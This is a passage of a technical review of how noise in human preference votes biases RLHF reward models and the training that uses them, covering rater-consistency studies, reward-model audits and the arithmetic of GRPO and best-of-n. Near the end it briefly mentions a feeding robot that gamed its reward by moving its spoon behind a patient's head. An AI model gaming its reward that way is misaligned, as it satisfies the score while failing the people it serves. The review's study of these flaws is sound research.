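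Inconsistency seems routine by a broader measure. The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar prompts they had rated. But similar prompts can receive different answers that deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 conflicting pairs more closely and found that the prompts were nearly always identical, but the answers matched in only 65 pairs.

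PluriHarms allows a rough comparison of topics with the same raters. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent despite different wording:

| Request | Average harm scores for the two wordings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48 and 49 | 22% |
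| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

Raters seem much less consistent on the two technical requests. Part of the contrast comes from the scale, since a rater who scores a harmless question near 0 has little room to vary. On the reactor request, the wording evidently shifted many raters' scores in the same direction, which random error can't explain. One version asks for a way to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and raters may have had good reason to find it worse. The software request is the best evidence of noise, because many individual scores differ between versions even though the averages match.

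### Does inconsistency make raters more permissive?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent PluriHarms raters tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average score. This fits the 13-point gap between the two halves of raters mentioned earlier. If inconsistency itself makes people more permissive, noise on safety topics lowers harm ratings, and a reward model trained on these ratings would penalise harmful content too little.

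Random answers also pull a rater's average towards the middle of the scale, but by a rough estimate from the published scores, this effect is too weak to explain the 13-point gap. The paper gives average scores for 14 of the requests, and their mean is 55. If the whole dataset is similar, the consistent half averages about 62. Raters who answered entirely at random would then average only 12 points lower, and raters who answered a fifth of the questions at random would average about 2 points lower.

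Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency is a bigger problem. They sorted the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied, which they interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The measure doesn't use repeated questions, so a perfectly reliable rater can get a high ratio if the requests within a theme differ in severity.

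Suppose two raters never change their minds and score every request either 0 or 100. The strict rater gives a score of 100 to 90% of the requests in a serious theme and 60% of an equally large group of milder requests. The lenient rater gives that score to 50% of the requests in the serious theme and 20% of the milder ones.

| Rater | Average harm score | Variance within the serious theme | Variance overall | Inconsistency ratio |
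|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75 | 900 | 1,875 | 0.48 |
| Lenient | 35 | 2,500 | 2,275 | 1.10 |

The lenient rater looks more than twice as inconsistent as the strict rater, although neither makes any errors. This is because the strict rater's scores for the serious theme are concentrated at the top of the scale, where they cannot vary much.

The result depends on the milder requests having no theme of their own. If they formed a second theme, the two raters' average ratios would be almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.90. In PluriHarms, the themes describe kinds of harm and a request could have none, while the random sets came from all of a rater's scores. A bounded scale could therefore produce a strong negative correlation even among perfectly consistent raters, though the size of the correlation would depend on the mix of requests. The correlation of −0.65 is thus weak evidence that noise itself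 makes people permissive.

The same doubt applies to the study's finding that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority judgement on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues determined the majority by repeatedly drawing five raters and checking whether most of them scored the request above 50. In the appendix, they report that 17 requests changed when they kept only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they kept only the less consistent half. Some requests near 50 would change with any group of raters, so isolating the effect of inconsistency would require a comparison with randomly chosen halves. If the ratio partly measures leniency, the filter also removes people who hold a different view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

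### Do some groups give noisier feedback?

If noise varied with age, education or nationality, a standard reward model would give some groups less influence than others. Ghafouri and colleagues found little sign that it does. They tried to predict the inconsistency ratios of 97 PluriHarms raters from race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits, but none of these explained much. The largest demographic difference was 0.044, for women compared with other raters, on a ratio that averages roughly 0.9. An analysis of PRISM gave a similar result.

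The variance between themes was 0.036, more than four times the variance between raters (0.008). But a theme also gets a high ratio if it mixes mild and severe requests, so this difference may not mean that noise depends mainly on the topic.

Liu, Lu and Sun fitted a model to PRISM in which β depends on a rater's background, and they instead report significant differences between groups. The two findings may be compatible, because the PluriHarms analysis had only 97 raters and could easily have missed modest differences. For example, the uncertainty for Black raters is consistent with a difference of about 0.1. A much larger dataset can make small differences statistically significant.

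The studies also measure different things. Ghafouri and colleagues compare a rater's scores with that rater's other scores, while Liu, Lu and Sun measure how closely votes follow a single reward that everyone shares. Suppose the members of a group vote carefully, with β = 1, and the reward gap between answers is always 2. They share the majority's preferences on 80% of the pairs and have the opposite preferences on the rest. They will vote in line with the shared reward only 73% of the time, and the model will estimate their β at about 0.5. A significant difference in β could therefore reflect disagreement, and neither study shows that any group makes more random errors. Asking members of each group the same questions twice would test for random errors more directly.

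### Fatigue and distress

Raters' working conditions may add noise to preference data, but nobody has measured this yet. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who label under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often work for the same kinds of contractor as people who compare chatbot answers. There is little direct evidence of strain in people who compare chatbot answers, and none that it changes their votes.

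The paper illustrates the possible size of the effect with invented numbers. If 20% of votes come from strained raters, and strain makes each of them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of that answer, and the reward model would learn a margin of 0.12. This margin is small for one pair, but it would recur across every prompt of that type.

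This kind of strain would be hard to find with the usual checks. Asking the same person twice would reveal it only if their condition changed in between. Comparing raters would miss it if they all worked under the same conditions, and their agreement could even make the data look more reliable. The paper suggests looking for votes that drift during a session or shift after a rise in distressing material. This would require time stamps and rater identities, which public datasets don't always include.

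## What audits of trained reward models show

If unequal noise biases rewards as the theory predicts, trained reward models should have smaller margins on topics where raters are less consistent, and they should give too little weight to attributes that are hard to check. Researchers have audited many reward models for such faults, but rarely with rater noise in mind, so most of their findings have several possible explanations.

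### Pairs on which raters split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual votes behind two datasets that had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four votes each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five ratings each. Raters favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

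The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and found ten sources of disagreement. One pair could have several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
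| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than mistakes. But the table shows only what raters could have disagreed about, so it does not show whether each rater would vote the same way again. A hurried rater may choose the longer answer without reading both, and the researchers would have counted that as personal preference.

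They then trained reward models on each dataset, using either the majority's choice or every vote. The table gives the average probability the models assigned to the answer they scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on the better answer | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Raters split | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
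| Most raters call it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |

A reward model trained on all votes would give disputed pairs much smaller margins if it had unlimited data and could recognise those pairs. In practice, the margins on disputed pairs were almost as large as those on undisputed pairs. A disputed pair had a smaller margin than another pair only 44 to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance. Models that also predicted the spread of ratings did better, at up to 65%, so the text contains some clues about which answers will divide people.

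The dissenting votes affected disputed and undisputed pairs alike. When the training data include every vote, the MultiPref figures, converted into margins, fall from about 1.30 to 0.70 for undisputed pairs and from 1.37 to 0.68 for disputed pairs. Similarly, in the earlier example, cookery and tax law shared one margin, and the noisy topic compressed it for both. Part of the drop may occur because several votes per pair also make overfitting harder. A network can recognise whole topics more easily than disputed pairs, so it could still compress margins more on noisy topics than on others.

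### Accuracy by domain

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Accuracy can't detect compression, because halving every margin in a domain leaves the ranking within each pair unchanged. Measured accuracy also depends on the noise in the test votes. If the true reward gap between answers is always 2, a perfect reward model's accuracy will be 15 percentage points lower in a domain where the test raters have β = 0.5 than in one where they have β = 1.

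Large margins don't guarantee accuracy either. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compared reward models trained the same way on four datasets. Two of the datasets produced fairly large margins but lower accuracy than a third, which the paper attributes to weaker links between their examples and the test data.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers in different styles, and then four prompts that each suited one of the answers. These are the results for the best standard reward model:

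| Domain | Right answer beats one rival | Right answer beats all three |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |

Human votes didn't determine the right answers, so noise in test votes can't explain the differences between categories. Noise in the training votes might, but Zhou and Li offer a simpler explanation for reasoning, which is that all the mathematical and coding answers were correct and a correct derivation leaves little room for differences in style. Their "safety" prompts were also harmless and only sounded alarming. When Zhou and Li simply asked a general language model to score each answer, it showed a similar pattern, with 49% on chat and 51% on safety but 33% on writing and 42% on reasoning. This suggests that writing and reasoning were harder in this test for reasons unrelated to votes.

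The ranking of domains by reward model accuracy also changes with the test. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models against real human votes, and both were most accurate on mathematics, at 87.5% and 70.8%, compared with 73.9% and 57.3% on coding. Mathematical answers in ordinary use can be right or wrong, which gives both raters and reward models a larger difference to detect.

By contrast, four standard reward models did barely better than guessing on creative writing, averaging 52.7% accuracy on WritingPreferenceBench. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces this benchmark, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. It excludes texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length, so the remaining pairs differ mainly in creativity, style and emotional effect.

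Scores varied among the four models. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far too high to be luck. The paper also lists identical English scores in all eight genres for two different models, so one set is probably a copying error. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before judging averaged about 65% across both languages, and the best of them reached 81.8% in English. If label errors are random, at most about 18% of the English labels can be wrong, so the standard models missed a detectable difference.

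Random noise in the training votes can't fully explain this, because as long as raters choose the better text more than half the time, a model trained on enough votes would still rank it first. The standard models may have seen too few votes on creative writing, or they may have learned to rely on errors and length, cues that the benchmark removed. The second explanation fits the theory of weight shifting, but testing it would require knowing how consistently the original raters judged style.

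### Which attributes count

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured attribute weights more directly. They had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each result without the added feature, so that both versions in each pair carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

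Four reward models trained on the same preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The figure was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model.

Part of this pattern was already in the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models amplify such small imbalances.

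The audit measures which version of an answer scores higher, not by how much. A vote share of 54.4% corresponds to a margin of only 0.18, but a reward model with that margin will score the technical version higher every time if the two answers are otherwise identical. A weight that matches the votes exactly can therefore look like an extreme preference. This doesn't explain why people in the audit tended to reject features that the reward models rewarded. Jargon may have gained weight because it often accompanies expertise that raters couldn't check. Or the original raters may have liked the jargon itself, while people in the audit noticed it more because little else differed between the versions.

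An older study of human ratings comes closer to linking an attribute's weight to its noise. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 texts, mostly written by the language models of the time, and another group to rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Crowdworkers also agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). In a second experiment, when the text sounded assertive, crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors that the researchers had found.

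This is what we would expect if attributes that are hard to see get less weight. However, Hosking and colleagues used crowdworkers' noisy marks for factual errors as a predictor in a regression. Noise in a predictor tends to shrink its estimated effect, so part of the low weight could come from the audit rather than the ratings. People may also mind a refusal more than one wrong detail. The researchers had carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error in the second experiment, and a regression on marks of that quality would give a less biased estimate.

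### Dialects

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, took 1,843 pairs from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and used rules to convert them into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Accuracy fell in all 17 reward models they tested, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant in 12 models.

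Every model also scored the mainstream version of an answer higher than its AAL version, even when the prompt was in AAL. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

The contrast suggests that the conversion causes some of the effect. AAL speakers who checked the respelling rules rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, and a reward model may score odd spellings as mistakes. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they came mostly from social media and had no prompts.

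Mire and colleagues show that African American Language (AAL) is rare in preference datasets, which they consider a plausible partial explanation for reward models' lower accuracy on AAL. Prejudice is another possibility, since earlier research found that people are more likely to label AAL posts as offensive. Raters unfamiliar with AAL might also vote less consistently on it, but the study did not measure this. Inconsistent votes would shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad AAL answers, but would not by themselves make a reward model score an AAL answer below the same answer in mainstream English. That seems to require an error that raters share or a lack of AAL data.

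### Differences between groups

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared the average scores that eight reward models gave to abstracts from eight academic fields, which they treat as occupational groups. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a paper with a given title, and the models scored the abstract that experts had written. There were 2,000 examples per field. Average scores differed significantly between fields in all eight models, and the pattern in the largest, Nemotron-4-340B, correlated above 0.8 with the patterns in five others.

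Song and colleagues call this "group unfairness" because they assume the abstracts are equally good. But comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how reward levels differ between prompts, so noise in the votes has no predictable effect on those differences. Their finding that the best reward models are also the fairest is doubtful too, because their measure divides the largest gap between fields by the average score, and reward has no natural zero. A gap of 1 is 50% of an average of 2, but only 10% if we add 8 to every score. The measure can even be negative, and was −112% for one model.

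*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a reward model that scored identical answers higher when the prompt contained a white rather than a Black identity in 69% of cases, and a male rather than a female one in 74%. The same doubt about levels applies to these results. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that race and gender also predict the scores of reward models for images, in patterns that mirror real-world demographics. That points to the make-up of the training data more than to noisy votes as the cause.

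*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measures whose opinions reward models favour. Seven older models scored the possible answers to 493 survey questions, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models matched people from the South and people with less education best, and some religious groups and people with extreme political views worst. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group hardly improved its match with that group.

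Compression could produce some of this ranking. If a reward model's margins are so small that it gives two answers 50% each, it would score 0.95 on Elle's measure for a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.60 for a group that splits 90 to 10, whichever answer the second group prefers. Groups with divided opinions, or whose members answer surveys carelessly, would then look well represented.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) requires a reward model to rank answers correctly at the same rate for every group, which avoids comparing scores across prompts. But if one group votes less consistently, even a perfect model will match that group's votes less often. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) shows a related problem in algorithms that predict each annotator's labels. They made larger errors on annotators who disagreed more with others, which could be because those annotators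 were careless or because they judged carefully and reached different conclusions.

### A direct test of compression

A more direct test would compare a reward model's margins with trustworthy reference margins. Careful experts would rate pairs of answers in several domains, and researchers would fit a line in each:

model margin = a + b × reference margin.

If raters were half as consistent on tax law as on cookery, and the reward model recognised the topics, the slope b for tax law should be half the slope for cookery. Only the ratio of the slopes matters, because the units of reward are arbitrary. Label flips would also flatten the line at large gaps. If researchers always subtracted the mainstream answer's score from the African American Language (AAL) answer's score, the intercept a would measure any fixed penalty for the dialect.

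Noise in the reference margins could produce a false result. Suppose the reward model has no bias, but random errors account for 10% of the variation in the experts' cookery margins and 40% of that in their tax-law margins. Attenuation would reduce the slopes to 0.9 and 0.6 of their true values, and tax law would seem compressed by a third. Two independent sets of expert ratings solve this problem:

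b = cov(model margin, second set) / cov(first set, second set).

Random errors drop out of both covariances on average, but errors that the experts share do not. The experts' scale must also mean the same thing in every domain.

Researchers would then compare the slopes with a separate measure of rater noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives a simple way to separate passing errors from stable differences between raters. With votes recorded as +1 or −1,

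(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement of one rater with themselves) = τ/2,

where τ is the variance between raters' own average votes on the question. If everyone tosses a coin, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, the rates are 50% and 0%, and τ is 1. Stable mistakes also count towards τ.

A shallow slope could have several causes, but each would leave a different trace:

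| Cause of a shallow slope | What else researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Random rater noise | Raters contradict themselves, and more votes don't restore the slope |
| Genuine disagreement | Raters repeat their own votes but differ from one another |
| Too little data | The slope rises as researchers add votes |
| Quality that the network can't detect | The slope stays shallow even after training on expert labels |

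Training a second reward model on expert labels for the same pairs would be a useful control. If the model trained on ordinary votes had a shallow slope for tax law and the one trained on expert labels did not, the votes would be the cause.

Nobody appears to have published this test. The closest work concerns calibration, meaning whether answers that a reward model gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration for reward models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, and related it to accuracy in each category, but did not measure rater noise. *CHARM* (2025) compares reward models' scores for pairs of chatbots with results from Chatbot Arena, which come from ordinary visitors' votes. A reward model that had learned compressed margins from similar votes would match those results well.

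In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), adding label noise to the training data reduced a reward model's calibration error on RewardBench, probably because the model was overconfident and the noise shrank its margins. If so, the result is indirect evidence of compression, although the noise was artificial and the paper doesn't compare topics.

Suitable data are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that in PRISM no two people rate the same item, and that HelpSteer2's standard release contains only combined scores. MultiPref is more promising, because two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs on a five-point scale. Researchers could train a reward model on the crowdworkers' votes and use the two experts' judgments as independent sets of reference ratings. They would still have to ask some crowdworkers the same questions twice.

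## What the bias does when a model is trained against the reward

Halving the reward margins on tax law can limit how much a model's tax answers improve if the training method uses the size of the margins. It makes no difference if the method uses only the order of the answers, which halving doesn't change.

### Training with a penalty for drift

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

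π_ref × exp(r / τ),

where π_ref is the answer's probability under the starting model and r is its reward. Only the ratio r / τ matters, so halving every margin has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers and τ = 1. The trained model then gives the better one 88% of the time if the margin is 2 and 73% of the time if it is 1. If the starting model gives the better answer only 10% of the time, the figures are 45% and 23%.

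When noise halves the reward margins on tax law but not on cookery, the model therefore improves less on tax law. Lowering the penalty τ for every topic would restore the tax answers but optimize the cookery answers too strongly. Developers would need to set a separate penalty for each topic based on how much the noise had compressed its margins, which they cannot determine from votes alone.

The smaller change seems sensible when votes are scarce and the better answer is in doubt, since developers have less reason to trust noisy votes. But with enough votes, the order becomes certain even at low β, while the margin stays compressed, so training still changes the model less even though there is no longer a good reason for caution.

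### Slow training when scores are close together

Developers approach the ideal solution in small steps, usually with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of answers that score above average. Without rescaling, the update from each prompt is proportional to the differences between its answers' rewards, so halving the tax-law margins halves the update from tax-law prompts.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the language model is likely to write, so that reward variance is low. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. Halving every margin between scores quarters the variance and so raises the minimum time by about 59%, other things equal.

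The theorem uses the average variance over all training prompts, so it doesn't prove that one noisy topic among many clean ones will lag behind. *MMR1* (2025) shows that for a single prompt, the expected gain from one training step is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This is only a minimum, so a prompt with low variance could still improve faster than the result guarantees.

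Razin and colleagues also trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using the scores of a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixes of data and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, while the others correctly ranked 59 to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Yet the true reward rose significantly more slowly when the language model was trained against the sixth. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, though both figures are rough because there were only six reward models. Accuracy matters more in longer training, where the gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse.

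The researchers first put all the reward models on a common scale, so the result concerns a reward model that separates likely answers poorly relative to its overall range, not one whose scores are all compressed equally. A reward model with compressed tax-law margins would have the same fault on tax-law prompts, and rescaling all its scores together would not remove it.

*ReDit* (2025) builds on this theory by adding random noise to rewards that take only a few values, which increases their variance and speeds up training. This result does not support using noisy raters, because the added noise leaves the expected reward unchanged, whereas wrong votes shrink the margins that the reward model learns.

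*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same research group, later showed that variance at the start of training is only part of the explanation. The researchers simulated a case where the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and where the model starts out more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Training on the exact rewards first made the model give the mediocre answer nearly every time. Progress then stalled because the model's answers rarely differed in reward, which left it little to learn from. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the model moved straight to the best one.

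This suggests that label flips are particularly dangerous, because they can nearly erase the difference between an excellent answer and a decent one. If decent answers are more common at the start, training could stall on them. However, the simulation had only one prompt and no drift penalty, and nobody seems to have tested this with flipped labels. Shang and colleagues did train four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, even for versions of accuracy that ignored errors that are harmless according to the theory.

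### Methods that cancel the scale

Uniform compression does not affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. But a wrong order does more harm in best-of-n than in drift-penalised training. In the earlier example, compression put a charming, inaccurate answer 0.5 ahead of an accurate one that was truly better by 1. From an even start with τ = 1, drift-penalised training would give the inaccurate answer 62% of the time, while best-of-n would choose it over the accurate one every time.

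Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, cancels scale in a different way. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. Scores of 4, 2, 2 and 0 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the same advantages.

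*f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves that with large groups, and without GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates, each update gives an answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(advantage / τ). This is equivalent to penalizing drift from π_ref with a strength of τ times the spread of rewards on the prompt. Compressing the rewards therefore weakens the penalty in the same proportion and leaves the update unchanged. For example, if two answers start out equally likely and τ = 1, the first update raises the better one to 88% whether its reward is higher by 2 or by 1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the spread falls as the model settles on one answer, which weakens the penalty further.

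GRPO doesn't correct distortions in the order or relative spacing of answers. Suppose an excellent answer's true reward is 4 higher than a bad answer's, and a decent answer's is 2 higher. Without noise, the excellent answer's advantage is 1.22 higher than the decent one's. If raters compare both only with the bad answer and the flip rate is 25%, the fitted margins shrink to 1.05 and 0.80, and the difference in advantage falls to 0.56.

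### The price of dividing by the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges errors in the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as true quality plus random error. The standard deviation then includes both, and every prompt gets an update of the same size, however much of the variance is error. If real differences have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, real differences account for 80% of the variance. If noise in the votes halves the real differences and the errors stay the same, that share falls to 50%. GRPO restores the tax-law updates to full size, but half of the variance behind them is now error.

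Near-ties are the extreme case. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight answers in which seven have equal rewards and one is higher by the smallest possible step. The higher answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if one answer were right and seven wrong. When real differences are about as small as the sampling error, the sign of the advantage depends on which people happened to respond. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives that, after the division, the unavoidable random error in a prompt's updates is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Halving the margins would therefore quadruple this error.

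Some versions of GRPO leave out the division. Dr. GRPO, for example, only subtracts the mean (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this change on Llama-3.1-8B with a reward model trained on preferences. The model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing. In mathematics, where a program checked the answers and the rewards contained no such noise, the division made little difference. This contrast supports their explanation, although leaving out the division also changes the strength of the drift penalty relative to the reward.

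But without the division, compression matters again. A compromise is to divide by the spread of rewards over the whole batch. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that each prompt's total squared advantage is then proportional to its reward variance. If tax law and cookery have equally many prompts but tax-law margins are half as large, tax law accounts for 20% of the total squared advantage instead of 50%.

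### Unequal scales in practice

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes another compromise, which sorts users into groups with similar preferences and compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for that group. In one task, a language model predicted which of four films a user would watch next. The model was right 65.8% of the time with this method and 63.8% with ordinary GRPO. This shows that the choice of scale matters, but the rewards came from checking the prediction, so the experiment involved no rater noise.

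Applied to topics, the method would cancel the difference in compression between tax law and cookery without enlarging the small reward differences between nearly tied answers in either topic. However, it would also make advantages depend on the overall reward level for each prompt, which comparisons don't determine. If every answer to a prompt scored below the topic's average, all of them would get negative advantages. On average this doesn't favour one answer over another, but it makes the updates noisier.

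The clearest evidence of damage from unequal scales comes from AI feedback. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three specialist models taught mathematics, coding and instruction-following to one student model. The student wrote answers, and the relevant specialist's feedback on each word was how much more or less likely the specialist was than the student to write that word. Compared with the feedback overall, instruction-following feedback was 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out, and mathematics feedback was about half as spread out. In a mid-sized student, instruction-following initially supplied 94% of the combined gradient, which determines how training changes the model's weights.

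With these scales, the students did not improve in mathematics when they were allowed long answers. Rescaling each subject's feedback by its spread raised average scores by 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points, with the largest gains in mathematics. Most of the benefit came from scaling down the instruction-following feedback rather than scaling up the mathematics feedback.

A subject with small-scale feedback can therefore lose out even when the feedback is good. But the spreads here differed by a factor of about five to nine. Expert agreement rates on research reports implied that arts margins were about three-quarters as large as law margins, so we would expect differences in noise of that size to have a much milder effect.

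### How selection rewards errors

Rater noise can also make rewards too high. Any method that searches for high scores will tend to find answers whose scores are too high by mistake, an effect called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for normally distributed quality and errors. If the true quality of the candidates has a spread (standard deviation) of s and the errors in their scores a spread of e, the winner's score is too high on average by

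κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, or 1.77 for 16 candidates. With a true spread of 1, an error spread of 0.5 overstates the winner by about 0.4, and one of 1.5 by about 2.2. The winner on the noisier topic gets the higher average score, 3.2 against 2.0, but has the lower true quality, 1.0 against 1.6.

This matters most when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose the average answer scores 0 and they keep every answer that scores above 2. They will keep about 4% of answers on the topic with the smaller errors and 13% on the topic with the larger errors. The kept answers average 2.0 in true quality on the first topic and 0.9 on the second. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, notes that applying one cutoff to raw scores is known to over-admit noisier groups. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit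 Variance* (2020) studies the same problem when a selector chooses between candidates from two groups without knowing that one group's estimates are noisier.

Unequal errors can also make selection worse within a single prompt. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that if the size of the errors depends on an answer's true quality, best-of-n with enough samples converges on the quality level where the errors are largest, even if that is worse than picking at random. Suppose good answers have a true quality of 1 and errors with a spread of 0.25, while bad answers have a true quality of 0 and errors with a spread of 1. With eight of each, the top score averages 1.36 among the good answers and 1.42 among the bad ones. With 128 of each, the averages are about 1.6 and 2.6, so best-of-n nearly always picks a bad answer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*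 (2026) likewise finds that larger samples can make the chosen answers worse when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

### From noisy votes to errors in the score

Scores contain errors partly because the number of votes is limited. If n votes determine a margin and a share p of raters favours the better answer, the fitted margin has a random error of about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). With a true gap of 2 and 25 votes, the fitted margin is 2 ± 0.62 when β = 1 and 1 ± 0.45 when β = 0.5.

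The absolute error is therefore slightly smaller on the noisier topic, but the error relative to the margin is larger, at 45% instead of 31%. Noisy votes alone would not produce an error spread of 1.5 on one topic and 0.5 on another. That difference would also require far fewer votes on the first topic, or answers unlike those that raters had judged.

With 100 times as many votes, both random errors fall by a factor of ten, but the second margin is still 1 because more data doesn't remove the compression. Hu and Tang observed the drop in random error in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the versions that scored best on a small test. The final scores exceeded accuracy on unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Extra votes help less if training leads the model to answers unlike any in the data,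 as happened with the feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's head.

Whether the winner on a noisy topic scores too low or too high therefore depends on the amount of data. Suppose β = 0.5 and true quality has a spread of 1, so differences in true quality give the scores a spread of 0.5. If the errors also have a spread of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score and an average true quality of 1.25, because compression and the winner's curse cancel exactly. Its score is on average 0.6 too low if the error spread is 0.25, and 1.2 too high if it is 1. In this model, the two effects balance when the error variance is β(1 − β) times the true variance, whatever the number of candidates.

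The training methods differ in the quality of the chosen answers. The table gives the average gain in true quality over the starting model, with a true spread of 1 and τ = 1. The figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward scores | Ideal drift-penalised solution | GRPO after one update | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
| Margins halved | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.77 |
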